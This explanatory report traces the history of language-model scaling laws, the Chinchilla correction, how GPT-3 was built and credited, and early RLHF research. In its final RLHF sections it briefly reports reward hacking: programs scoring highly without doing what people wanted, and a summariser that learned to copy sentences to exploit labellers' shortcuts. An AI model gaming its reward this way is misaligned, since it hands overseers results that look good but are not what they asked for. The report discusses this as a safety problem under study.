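S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that would remain if a model of size N trained forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Enlarging the model on a fixed compute budget reduces the first term but raises the second, because a larger model gets fewer training steps. The total loss is lowest at the size where a slight change would reduce one term by as much as it raises the other.

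Solving for this point gave N ∝ C^0.71. Direct measurements gave N ∝ C^0.73, and they recommended this scaling. The rest of the budget goes to data, so D ∝ C^0.27.

| Compute multiplied by | Parameters multiplied by | Training tokens multiplied by | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 11% lower |
| 100 | 29 | 3.5 | 21% lower |
| 1,000 | 155 | 6.5 | 29% lower |

In the first row, 10^0.73 is 5.4 and 10^0.27 is 1.9, and their product is 10. For the loss, 10^−0.050 is 0.89, a fall of 11%.

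The work on batch sizes made this advice more practical. With ten times the compute, batch size would grow by about 74% and the number of training steps by only 7%, so nearly all of the extra data could go into larger batches. An organisation with enough chips could train a much larger model without waiting much longer for it.

Under this scheme, training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above its eventual level. Researchers at the time typically trained smaller models until they had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if its training stopped early. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

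### What the paper itself warned about

Kaplan and his co-authors expected their power laws to stop holding at some point, because under them the loss keeps falling towards zero, and the actual loss has to level off somewhere above zero.

They also found that two of their formulas would eventually conflict. If training data grows as slowly as they advised, the compute formula at some point predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a model of a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, though they thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They described it as "still many orders of magnitude away", but GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of their estimate.

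One of the caveats they listed also came close to one of the later corrections. They noted that they hadn't tried higher learning rates, which make larger adjustments at each training step, for runs that stopped early, and their advice depended on such short runs.

A lower loss also didn't guarantee a more useful model. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model could do, and that researchers would still have to test whether it led to better results on real tasks.

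### Images, mathematics and transfer

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of data, including images, video and mathematical problems. They separated the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because the data itself is unpredictable, from the reducible loss, which is the rest. In each domain, the reducible loss followed a power law as compute increased.

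Separating the irreducible loss from the loss a better model could remove changes how large an improvement appears. Suppose the irreducible loss of some text is 1.7 nats and a new model lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.9. The total has fallen by only 5%, but the removable part has fallen by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. The separation also fixed a weakness of the January paper, whose formulas had no irreducible term.

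In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much training on ordinary text helps a model learn something more specialised. They compared models pre-trained on a large language dataset with models of the same size trained from scratch. If a pre-trained model learns as much from 1 million specialised tokens as a model trained from scratch learns from 10 million, the pre-training has "transferred" the equivalent of 9 million tokens. When specialised data was scarce, pre-training in effect multiplied it, and the amount transferred followed a power law in the number of parameters and the size of the specialised dataset.

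This was a practical argument for building one large general model and adapting it to many uses. It attracted much less follow-up than the January paper, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) still noted how little research there was. Hernandez and his co-authors published their paper under OpenAI's name in February 2021, when Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan had just left or were leaving, so some of their last work at the company still became public.

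### The Chinchilla correction

The advice to put most new compute into larger models turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

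First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The loss formed a valley, too high for very small models and for very large ones, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

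L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.69 nats. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The best split depends on how quickly each penalty shrinks, with N ∝ C^(β / (α + β)).

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss among training runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
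| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. Their estimates of the best amount of data come to about 20 tokens per parameter, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1%, compared with 54.4%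 for Gopher.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into adjustments to the model's parameters, and its larger dataset was more likely to contain some of the test material. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale. But Chinchilla did better on nearly every test with a quarter of the parameters, as the smaller experiments had predicted.

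The DeepMind paper also has evidence about how far OpenAI's methods had spread. These were some of the largest language models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
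| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the similar amounts of data to the January 2020 paper and to GPT-3's training set-up. Several laboratories might have discovered independently that larger models work better, but they are less likely to have all chosen the same, much too small, amount of data without a common source. This is good evidence that OpenAI's publications influenced what others built, at least in the details, and that influence did not require anyone to leave OpenAI.

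### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the error to how OpenAI's team had set the learning rate. Engineers normally lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the small updates at the end reduce the loss further. OpenAI's team used the same schedule for all their models, ending after about 130 billion tokens, and used the loss at earlier points to estimate how shorter runs would do. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a short run with a schedule that matched its length. Hoffmann's team also thought that OpenAI's models were too small to show a slight bend in the trend.

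*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) later traced most of the gap to how the two teams had counted parameters. Every language model has embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token in its vocabulary. DeepMind's team included these in its count, while OpenAI's team left them out because the trends looked cleaner without them.

In a large model the embeddings hardly matter, but in a small one they can outnumber everything else. Pearce and Song estimated their number as about 47,500 times the cube root of the other parameters, which gives the following sizes:

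| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 20.2 million |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion |

From the first row to the last, the model grows a thousandfold by OpenAI's count, which leaves out the embeddings, but only about 180-fold by the full count. OpenAI also left out the compute the embeddings use, which changes which model looks best for a given compute budget. Both effects made the best size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it does. The problem would have disappeared with larger models, but many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million parameters.

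To check this, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's fitted formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, and counted parameters as OpenAI had, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent for parameters was 0.74 with DeepMind's original figures and 0.78 with a corrected version, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from OpenAI's type of learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation required it to fall. Their largest model had fewer than 5 million parameters, so these experiments are weak evidence about large ones, but the artificial results also support the parameter-counting explanation.

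Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated OpenAI's experiments at a larger scale. When they matched OpenAI's batch size and learning-rate schedule and left the model's final layer out of the count, they came close to the exponent they were trying to reproduce. That exponent was 0.88, which appears in one of OpenAI's graphs, while OpenAI recommended 0.73.

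As Pearce and Song summarise the findings, the largest cause was again the choice of what to count. The second was the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero at the start of training. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would take up the entire optimal training run of a model with 80 million parameters, so small models looked less efficient than they were. The third cause was that OpenAI hadn't fully tuned the other training settings.

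The two explanations agree on the main point, which is more credible because one team used mostly algebra and the other retrained the models. Kaplan and McCandlish's measurements were largely sound for the small models they studied, but they wrongly extrapolated to models a hundred times larger from a pattern that came partly from their way of counting.

DeepMind's study also had flaws. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed its data and questioned its reported confidence intervals. The third method's interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for such an experiment. Their corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46. This is closer to the other two methods' results, which strengthens the case for the rule of equal growth.

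### What the mistake cost

Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3.15 × 10^23. For a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute gives 6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10^23, so N is about 51 billion, less than a third of GPT-3's size.

| Use of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
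| OpenAI's scaling formula, taken literally | about 310 billion | about 170 billion |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | about 51 billion | about 1 trillion |

The first row assumes training at the critical batch size. GPT-3 was therefore smaller relative to its training data than the formula advised, but still more than three times larger than it should have been.

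DeepMind's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much this hurt performance. It predicts a loss of 1.98 nats for GPT-3 and 1.94 for the smaller model trained on more text. With the corrected figures, the losses are 2.01 and 1.99. Reducing loss by even 1 or 2% takes a lot more compute. A model of 34 to 40 billion parameters could have equalled GPT-3's loss with between 45% and 61% of its training compute. DeepMind's text was different from OpenAI's, so the exact losses wouldn't carry over, but OpenAI probably used about twice the compute it needed.

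GPT-3 also wasted computation after training, because it needed more than three times as much arithmetic to produce each token as a 51-billion-parameter model would have. Anyone who copied the design needed the same extra computation.

Both the original and the corrected formulas implied that a model trained with far more compute than GPT-2 would predict text far better. So although the papers were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training data, they were right that a much larger training run would be worthwhile, which mattered most for OpenAI's next decision.

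### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

The 20-token rule is meant to give the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of compute, but developers no longer follow it for every model. They often train small models on far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter.

They do this because the rule leaves out the cost of using a model, which Kaplan and colleagues had already given as a reason to prefer a smaller one. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as use does, so using a model has cost as much as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer, even though a larger one would have reached the same loss with less training compute.

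The best split also depends on the data. According to Pearce and Song, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that cleaner text favours somewhat larger models. An exponent measured on one laboratory's dataset is therefore only a first guess for another's.

Researchers also still disagree about the formula itself. *Skaling* (2026) combines exponents like those in DeepMind's formula with the structure of OpenAI's joint formula from 2020, in which shortages of parameters and data interact rather than simply add up. On one collection of training runs, the combined formula explained 99.8% of the variation in loss, compared with 99.5% for DeepMind's. When the range of runs was restricted, the figures were 99.5% and 95.4%. The combined formula didn't fit better in every comparison, but OpenAI's formula seems to have captured something about the relation between size and data that DeepMind's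 simpler formula left out.

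## Who built GPT-3, and who decided to make it so large?

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI's researchers had good reason to think that a much larger language model would work better, and Microsoft was about to supply ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips. OpenAI still had to decide how much of that computing power to use for a single model.

### Ten thousand chips at once

Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips at once to train one language model. OpenAI had already trained a slightly larger version of GPT-2 for the demonstration to Bill Gates, and Amodei didn't want another small increase in size. He thought the biggest possible model would give the company the longest lead over its competitors.

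At the time, researchers considered a model large-scale if they had trained it on a few dozen chips, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford saw ten chips as a luxury. Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the plan would work. Some argued for enlarging the model gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable.

By Hao's account, Amodei won because other leaders backed him, each for his own reason. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling Transformers, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Amodei became vice president of research soon afterwards, around November 2019, so the argument probably took place that summer or autumn. Other research projects at OpenAI were competing for support, and To Vima reports that Altman told the board in an email about the promotion that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate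 projects he doesn't believe in".

Tom Brown describes the decision to make GPT-3 so large as a response to evidence. In August 2020, in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (Brown, 2020), he listed three predictions behind the project: the loss would keep falling as models grew, larger models would learn more from examples in their prompts, and a lower loss would bring better results on practical tasks. He said all three had held up well enough for OpenAI to use about a hundred times more compute. He still gave only a 60% chance that the loss would stay on the predicted curve, though the physicists who had fitted the curve were more confident.

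These accounts are compatible. The formulas gave OpenAI a reason to build a larger model, and Amodei pushed for the largest one. But the formulas predicted improvement at every size, so they gave no stopping point and would have justified a model of 30 billion parameters just as well. The available chips and the leaders' willingness to take risks probably did more to determine GPT-3's size.

Amodei may not have got every chip he asked for. Brown and colleagues write that they trained their models on "part of" a Microsoft cluster, so either they used fewer than ten thousand chips or the cluster had grown beyond that number.

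Amodei's own accounts are more general. On his LinkedIn profile, he said he had led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still held the hypothesis in his "Big Blob of Compute" memo. That hypothesis explains why he favoured size, but not how OpenAI arrived at 175 billion parameters.

Kevin Roose's reporting gives Amodei a similarly large role. Roose's book on the AI race, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*. He conducted more than 150 interviews and obtained internal emails and chat messages, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). According to Znews' Vietnamese summary, *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, Amodei and his group led the work on GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Roose traces OpenAI's turn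 to large language models to the memo. Hao's book is the main evidence for the later argument over how far to go.

### Eight models and 300 billion tokens

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes, each on 300 billion tokens, to see whether performance would keep improving with size. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per batch | Compute in petaflop/s-days |
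|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 2.6 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 7.4 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 15.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 27.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 55.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 139 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 268 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 3,640 |

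The largest GPT-3 model took about seven times as much compute as the other seven models combined. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, though a more gradual plan would have included at least one in that range.

GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's. The model could process 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2. In alternate layers, each token could draw only on nearby tokens instead of all the earlier ones, which reduced the amount of computation. The team used McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei's gradient noise scale to help choose batch sizes. Brown called the design "quite outdated" and thought the model would do much better with improvements like those in T5, Google's language model. He said the main innovation was making the model very big.

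GPT-3 needed far more text than GPT-2's WebText could supply. Brown and colleagues therefore turned to Common Crawl, the kind of web archive that GPT-2's makers had avoided. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and used it to score every page from 0 to 1. A random draw then decided whether the page stayed. With their settings, the chance of keeping it was

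(2 − score)^−9

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, falling to less than 3% at 0.5 and about 0.2% at 0. They let in a few low-scoring pages so that the data would not all resemble their chosen examples. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also removed near-duplicate documents and added other collections.

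| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% |
| Enlarged WebText | 19 billion | 22% |
| First collection of books | 12 billion | 8% |
| Second collection of books | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They aren't proportional to the sizes of the sources, because the team sampled more often from the sources it considered better. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

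### Splitting the model across chips

A V100 chip has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. For every parameter, the training program must also store a gradient and two running averages that it uses to calculate the next adjustment. Even at two bytes for each of these numbers, the total is 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 chips before the model had processed any text.

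Speed was the other reason to use many chips. Nvidia rated the V100 at up to 125 trillion operations a second, but chips usually reach only a fraction of their rated speed in a large training run. At a quarter of the rated speed, one chip would have needed about 320 years to train GPT-3, and ten thousand chips about 12 days.

The team split the model across chips in two ways. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Several chips can share one multiplication if each holds a slice of the matrix, but they need very fast connections because they have to exchange partial results before any can continue. Engineers can also put different layers on different chips. This requires less communication, but the chips with later layers have to wait for the earlier ones to finish. To keep all the chips busy, engineers can feed several pieces of text through the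 model in succession.

Brown and colleagues combined both methods and chose the model's exact dimensions partly to spread the work evenly over the chips. They could choose the dimensions this way because Kaplan and McCandlish had found that a model's shape barely affects its loss.

Training on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million requires about 94,000 adjustments to the parameters. The chips have to combine their results for each adjustment, so one slow or broken chip can delay all the others. Using two bytes per number saves memory and time, but it rounds very small gradients to zero. A common remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before calculating the gradients and then divide the gradients by the same number. Aditya Ramesh, one of the GPT-3 researchers, experimented with this technique.

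The team also began with small batches of 32,000 tokens, increased the learning rate gradually at the start, and limited the size of the gradient so that one unusual batch couldn't change the model too much. They published these settings, but wrote only a few sentences about how they split the model.

### What each person did

The GPT-3 paper ends with a statement of who did what. The eight authors who left for Anthropic by February 2021 were Brown, Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei, Clark, Henighan and Askell. The last column of this table shows how many of them worked on each part.

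| Work | People credited | Left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Building the large models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting a model | Brown, Mann, Dhariwal, Amodei, Ryder, Ziegler, Wu | 3 of 7 |
| Training experiments | Brown, Amodei, Mann, Ryder | 3 of 4 |
| Predicting the gains from size | Kaplan, McCandlish | 2 of 2 |
| Collecting and filtering data | Mann, Radford | 1 of 2 |
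| Software for testing the models | Subbiah, Mann, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Henighan, Sastry | 6 of 8 |
| Early version of the splitting method | Child, Chen | 0 of 2 |
| Optimising OpenAI's clusters | Chess, Winter, Sigler, Hesse, Litwin, Berner | 0 of 6 |
| Fast low-level code for the chips | Gray | 0 of 1 |

Amodei "designed and led the research", according to the statement, and also worked on the code and the experiments. Radford, who had first shown that language models can learn from a few examples, advised the project. Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling such models. Clark led the analysis of ethical effects, and Askell helped run the tests in which people judged the model's writing.

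The other 23 authors were not in the group that left, though some later left OpenAI too. Sutskever, for example, founded Safe Superintelligence. Eight is the minimum number of authors who went to Anthropic, because it doesn't include any who joined later.

The future Anthropic staff were therefore a minority of the authors but most of the people who designed, forecast, ran and tested the experiment. The people who kept the clusters running and wrote the fastest code mostly stayed at OpenAI. The author list understates how many people took part. Brown and colleagues thank OpenAI's entire infrastructure and supercomputing teams, as well as Brockman, who helped run the tests even though the Amodeis had earlier kept him off the language project. Brown said that almost all of OpenAI had worked on GPT-3, and he thanked Google's T5 researchers for their advice by email. One expert quoted in *Understanding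 the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared the effort to a particle-accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different skills.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three ways. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction. A one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt usually added 10 to 100, depending on how many would fit. The tests did not change the model's parameters. Higher scores in this table are better, and the translation scores measure overlap with human translations.

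| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | – | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
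| French to English | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | – | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Reading with simple calculations (DROP) | – | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, and it sometimes beat systems trained specifically for the task. Brown and colleagues doubted that its record in French-to-English translation was a fair comparison, because they suspected that better systems existed.

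The loss stayed close to the predicted power law, but some abilities improved abruptly. When given examples, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit problems. GPT-3 was probably not just repeating answers from its training data. The team searched that data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1.

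Examples also helped with artificial puzzles. GPT-3 could remove random symbols from the middle of a word 67% of the time with examples but only 8% without them. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so the model seems to have learned the task from the prompt. For more familiar tasks, such as translation, Brown and colleagues couldn't tell how much the model was learning from the prompt and how much it was recognising from training.

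GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. It was right 49% of the time when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, no better than guessing. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model, averaged 69.0, and the best system averaged 89.0. Both had trained on examples of the tasks. None of the eight models could spell words backwards.

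The most worrying result came from a test of whether people could tell news articles written by GPT-3 from those written by humans. About 80 Americans read short articles of both kinds and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For articles by the smallest of the eight models, they were right 76% of the time.

### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the questions and answers from the tests used to evaluate it. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing passages that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, together with some of the surrounding text. But a bug caused the filter to miss overlaps in long documents such as books. By the time they found the bug, training the model again would have cost too much.

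The GPT-3 team made a "clean" version of each test, without the questions that overlapped with the training data, and compared the scores. In a quarter of the tests, more than half of the questions overlapped. Most scores hardly changed when the team removed these questions. On LAMBADA, for example, GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the clean questions and 86.4% on the full set. Some of the overlap was harmless, as in the DROP reading test, where the training data included the passages but not the questions or answers.

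Two results were more doubtful, and the team marked them with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the clean score was three points lower. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it was 2.6% lower, and the team found 132 of the 273 problems in the training data. They also left out several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

The checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain GPT-3's overall performance. They can't rule it out for individual tests, because the clean questions may be easier than the others. The mistake also shows a drawback of one enormous run, since a smaller model would have been cheap enough to retrain.

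### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3 in June 2020, the month after the paper appeared. Through the API, a customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. OpenAI had eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it never gave customers GPT-3's parameters.

Selling access was also practical. Holding GPT-3's parameters took at least eleven V100 GPUs, and Brown described the model as "incredibly expensive and inconvenient". But once the GPUs were in place, generating 100 pages of text used only a few cents' worth of electricity.

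Hao writes that Amodei had wanted OpenAI to build the model quickly but not release it immediately, and that Altman had agreed to those terms. Whether the API broke that agreement depends on what counts as a release, since OpenAI could choose its customers and cut off their access.

Those customers became a source of conflict. According to 龙, who summarises Roose's reporting in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the customers approved for the private test. Altman sent one, but Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. Altman also offered access to the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, but Clark stopped it. The complaint about the list is Amodei's account, and there could be an innocent explanation, such as customers joining after Altman sent the first list.

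Amodei doesn't seem to have objected to all commercial use. Shortly before he left, he wrote a memo calling OpenAI a "market" company, as opposed to one that worked for the public good. By To Vima's account, he thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

### Did Amodei lead GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Amodei clearly led GPT-3. The paper's contribution statement, published before the split, makes this explicit, and Radford and Sutskever, who didn't follow him to Anthropic, put their names to the paper. On GPT-2 he shared the senior role with Sutskever, so the common statement that he "led" both models is too strong.

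Many of the ideas behind GPT-3 came from Radford, Kaplan, McCandlish and Sutskever. The bolder claim that Amodei "pioneered" the project, mentioned in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, gives him too much credit for them. He also needed Altman's support to use so much of the company's computing power.

The interviews also call for some caution, because both sides of the later feud have reasons to emphasise Amodei's role. Amodei told people that Altman had played down his contributions, so Amodei's allies have an interest in correcting that. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees accuse the Amodeis of hypocrisy for warning about AI while speeding up the race, and the accusation is more damaging if Amodei was the driving force behind GPT-3.

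Amodei's most distinctive contribution was probably his push for such a large jump in model size. According to Hao, the colleagues who argued with him about scaling also expected to build larger models, but in smaller steps. If she is right, his insistence mainly affected how soon OpenAI reached 175 billion parameters.

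## Why did researchers worried about AI risk push for larger models?

Amodei argued for the largest model OpenAI could build while he was also in charge of research meant to make AI safe. He and his colleagues thought the safety research depended on building larger models, because the methods they wanted to test didn't work on weak ones. Critics have since called the two aims incompatible.

### Learning from human judgements

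In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high score, or reward. This works well in a video game, which has points. But nobody knows how to write a formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table, and a program may find ways to score highly without doing what people wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose six authors included Amodei and Tom Brown, replaced the formula with people's judgements. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

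A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When the first total is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Christiano and his co-authors also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 84%. The program then trains to maximise predicted reward while people keep judging new clips. Without those new judgements, the program could learn behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

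The method needed little human time. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. For a set of simulated robot tasks, they made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which takes under an hour. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, although the team had no formula for scoring one.

Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he had considered using computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, his manager at the time, persuaded him to go straight to feedback from real people.

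### From games to language

A backflip is easy to judge but reveals little about human values. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued that people often express complicated values in language. They also thought an AI system would need language to explain itself to the person judging it. Amodei and Brown were co-authors again. Amodei thought GPT-1 was too weak for this work.

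The first attempt to apply RLHF to language gave him some support. In mid-2017 Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an LSTM, an older type of network, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, started a larger project in 2018. By then Radford's team was working on GPT-2, and Irving's team had to build much of its own software for scaling and handling language models.

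Ziegler and his co-authors started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Hired labellers read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The team then trained GPT-2 to score highly, subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the newly trained model produces that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model produces it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a passage a hundred times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β. The penalty kept the model close to ordinary English. Without it, the model could learn to write nonsense that happened to score well.

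The method needed very little data to change a model's style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's cheerful or descriptive passages to the original's about 86% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference.

Training the model to summarise articles took about 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to the ones people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Labellers had instructions to penalise mistakes but not copying, and some of them treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

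The labellers also disagreed a great deal. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on cheerful writing and 46% on one set of summaries. A model that learns from such judgements may learn the labellers' shortcuts along with their preferences. This was a real safety problem that would have been hard to find by training a model to do backflips.

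### Did safety research need GPT-3?

Ziegler's results are a good argument for moving from games to language. But the model in this experiment had less than 0.5% of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show that safety researchers needed a model as large as GPT-3.

Some of their later ideas did need larger models. Christiano and Irving were interested in going beyond RLHF, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or by splitting a hard question into parts that a person could check. In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that he had expected these methods to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the methods didn't work well even on GPT-3.

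Christiano concluded that researchers could have waited for someone else to build the larger models and worked in the meantime on methods suited to smaller ones. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the early RLHF work. It is awkward for the founders' case, because the need for capable test models is a stronger reason for safety researchers to have access to them than to build them first.

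He still thinks the early start was worthwhile, because implementing a basic method shows how it fails and teaches researchers how to turn theory into working software. Before 2017, he writes, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to had no interest in the deeper problems of training AI on expensive human judgements because they thought it was impractical, an objection they could no longer make after RLHF.

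### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Critics had argued that RLHF makes AI more useful, and therefore more profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

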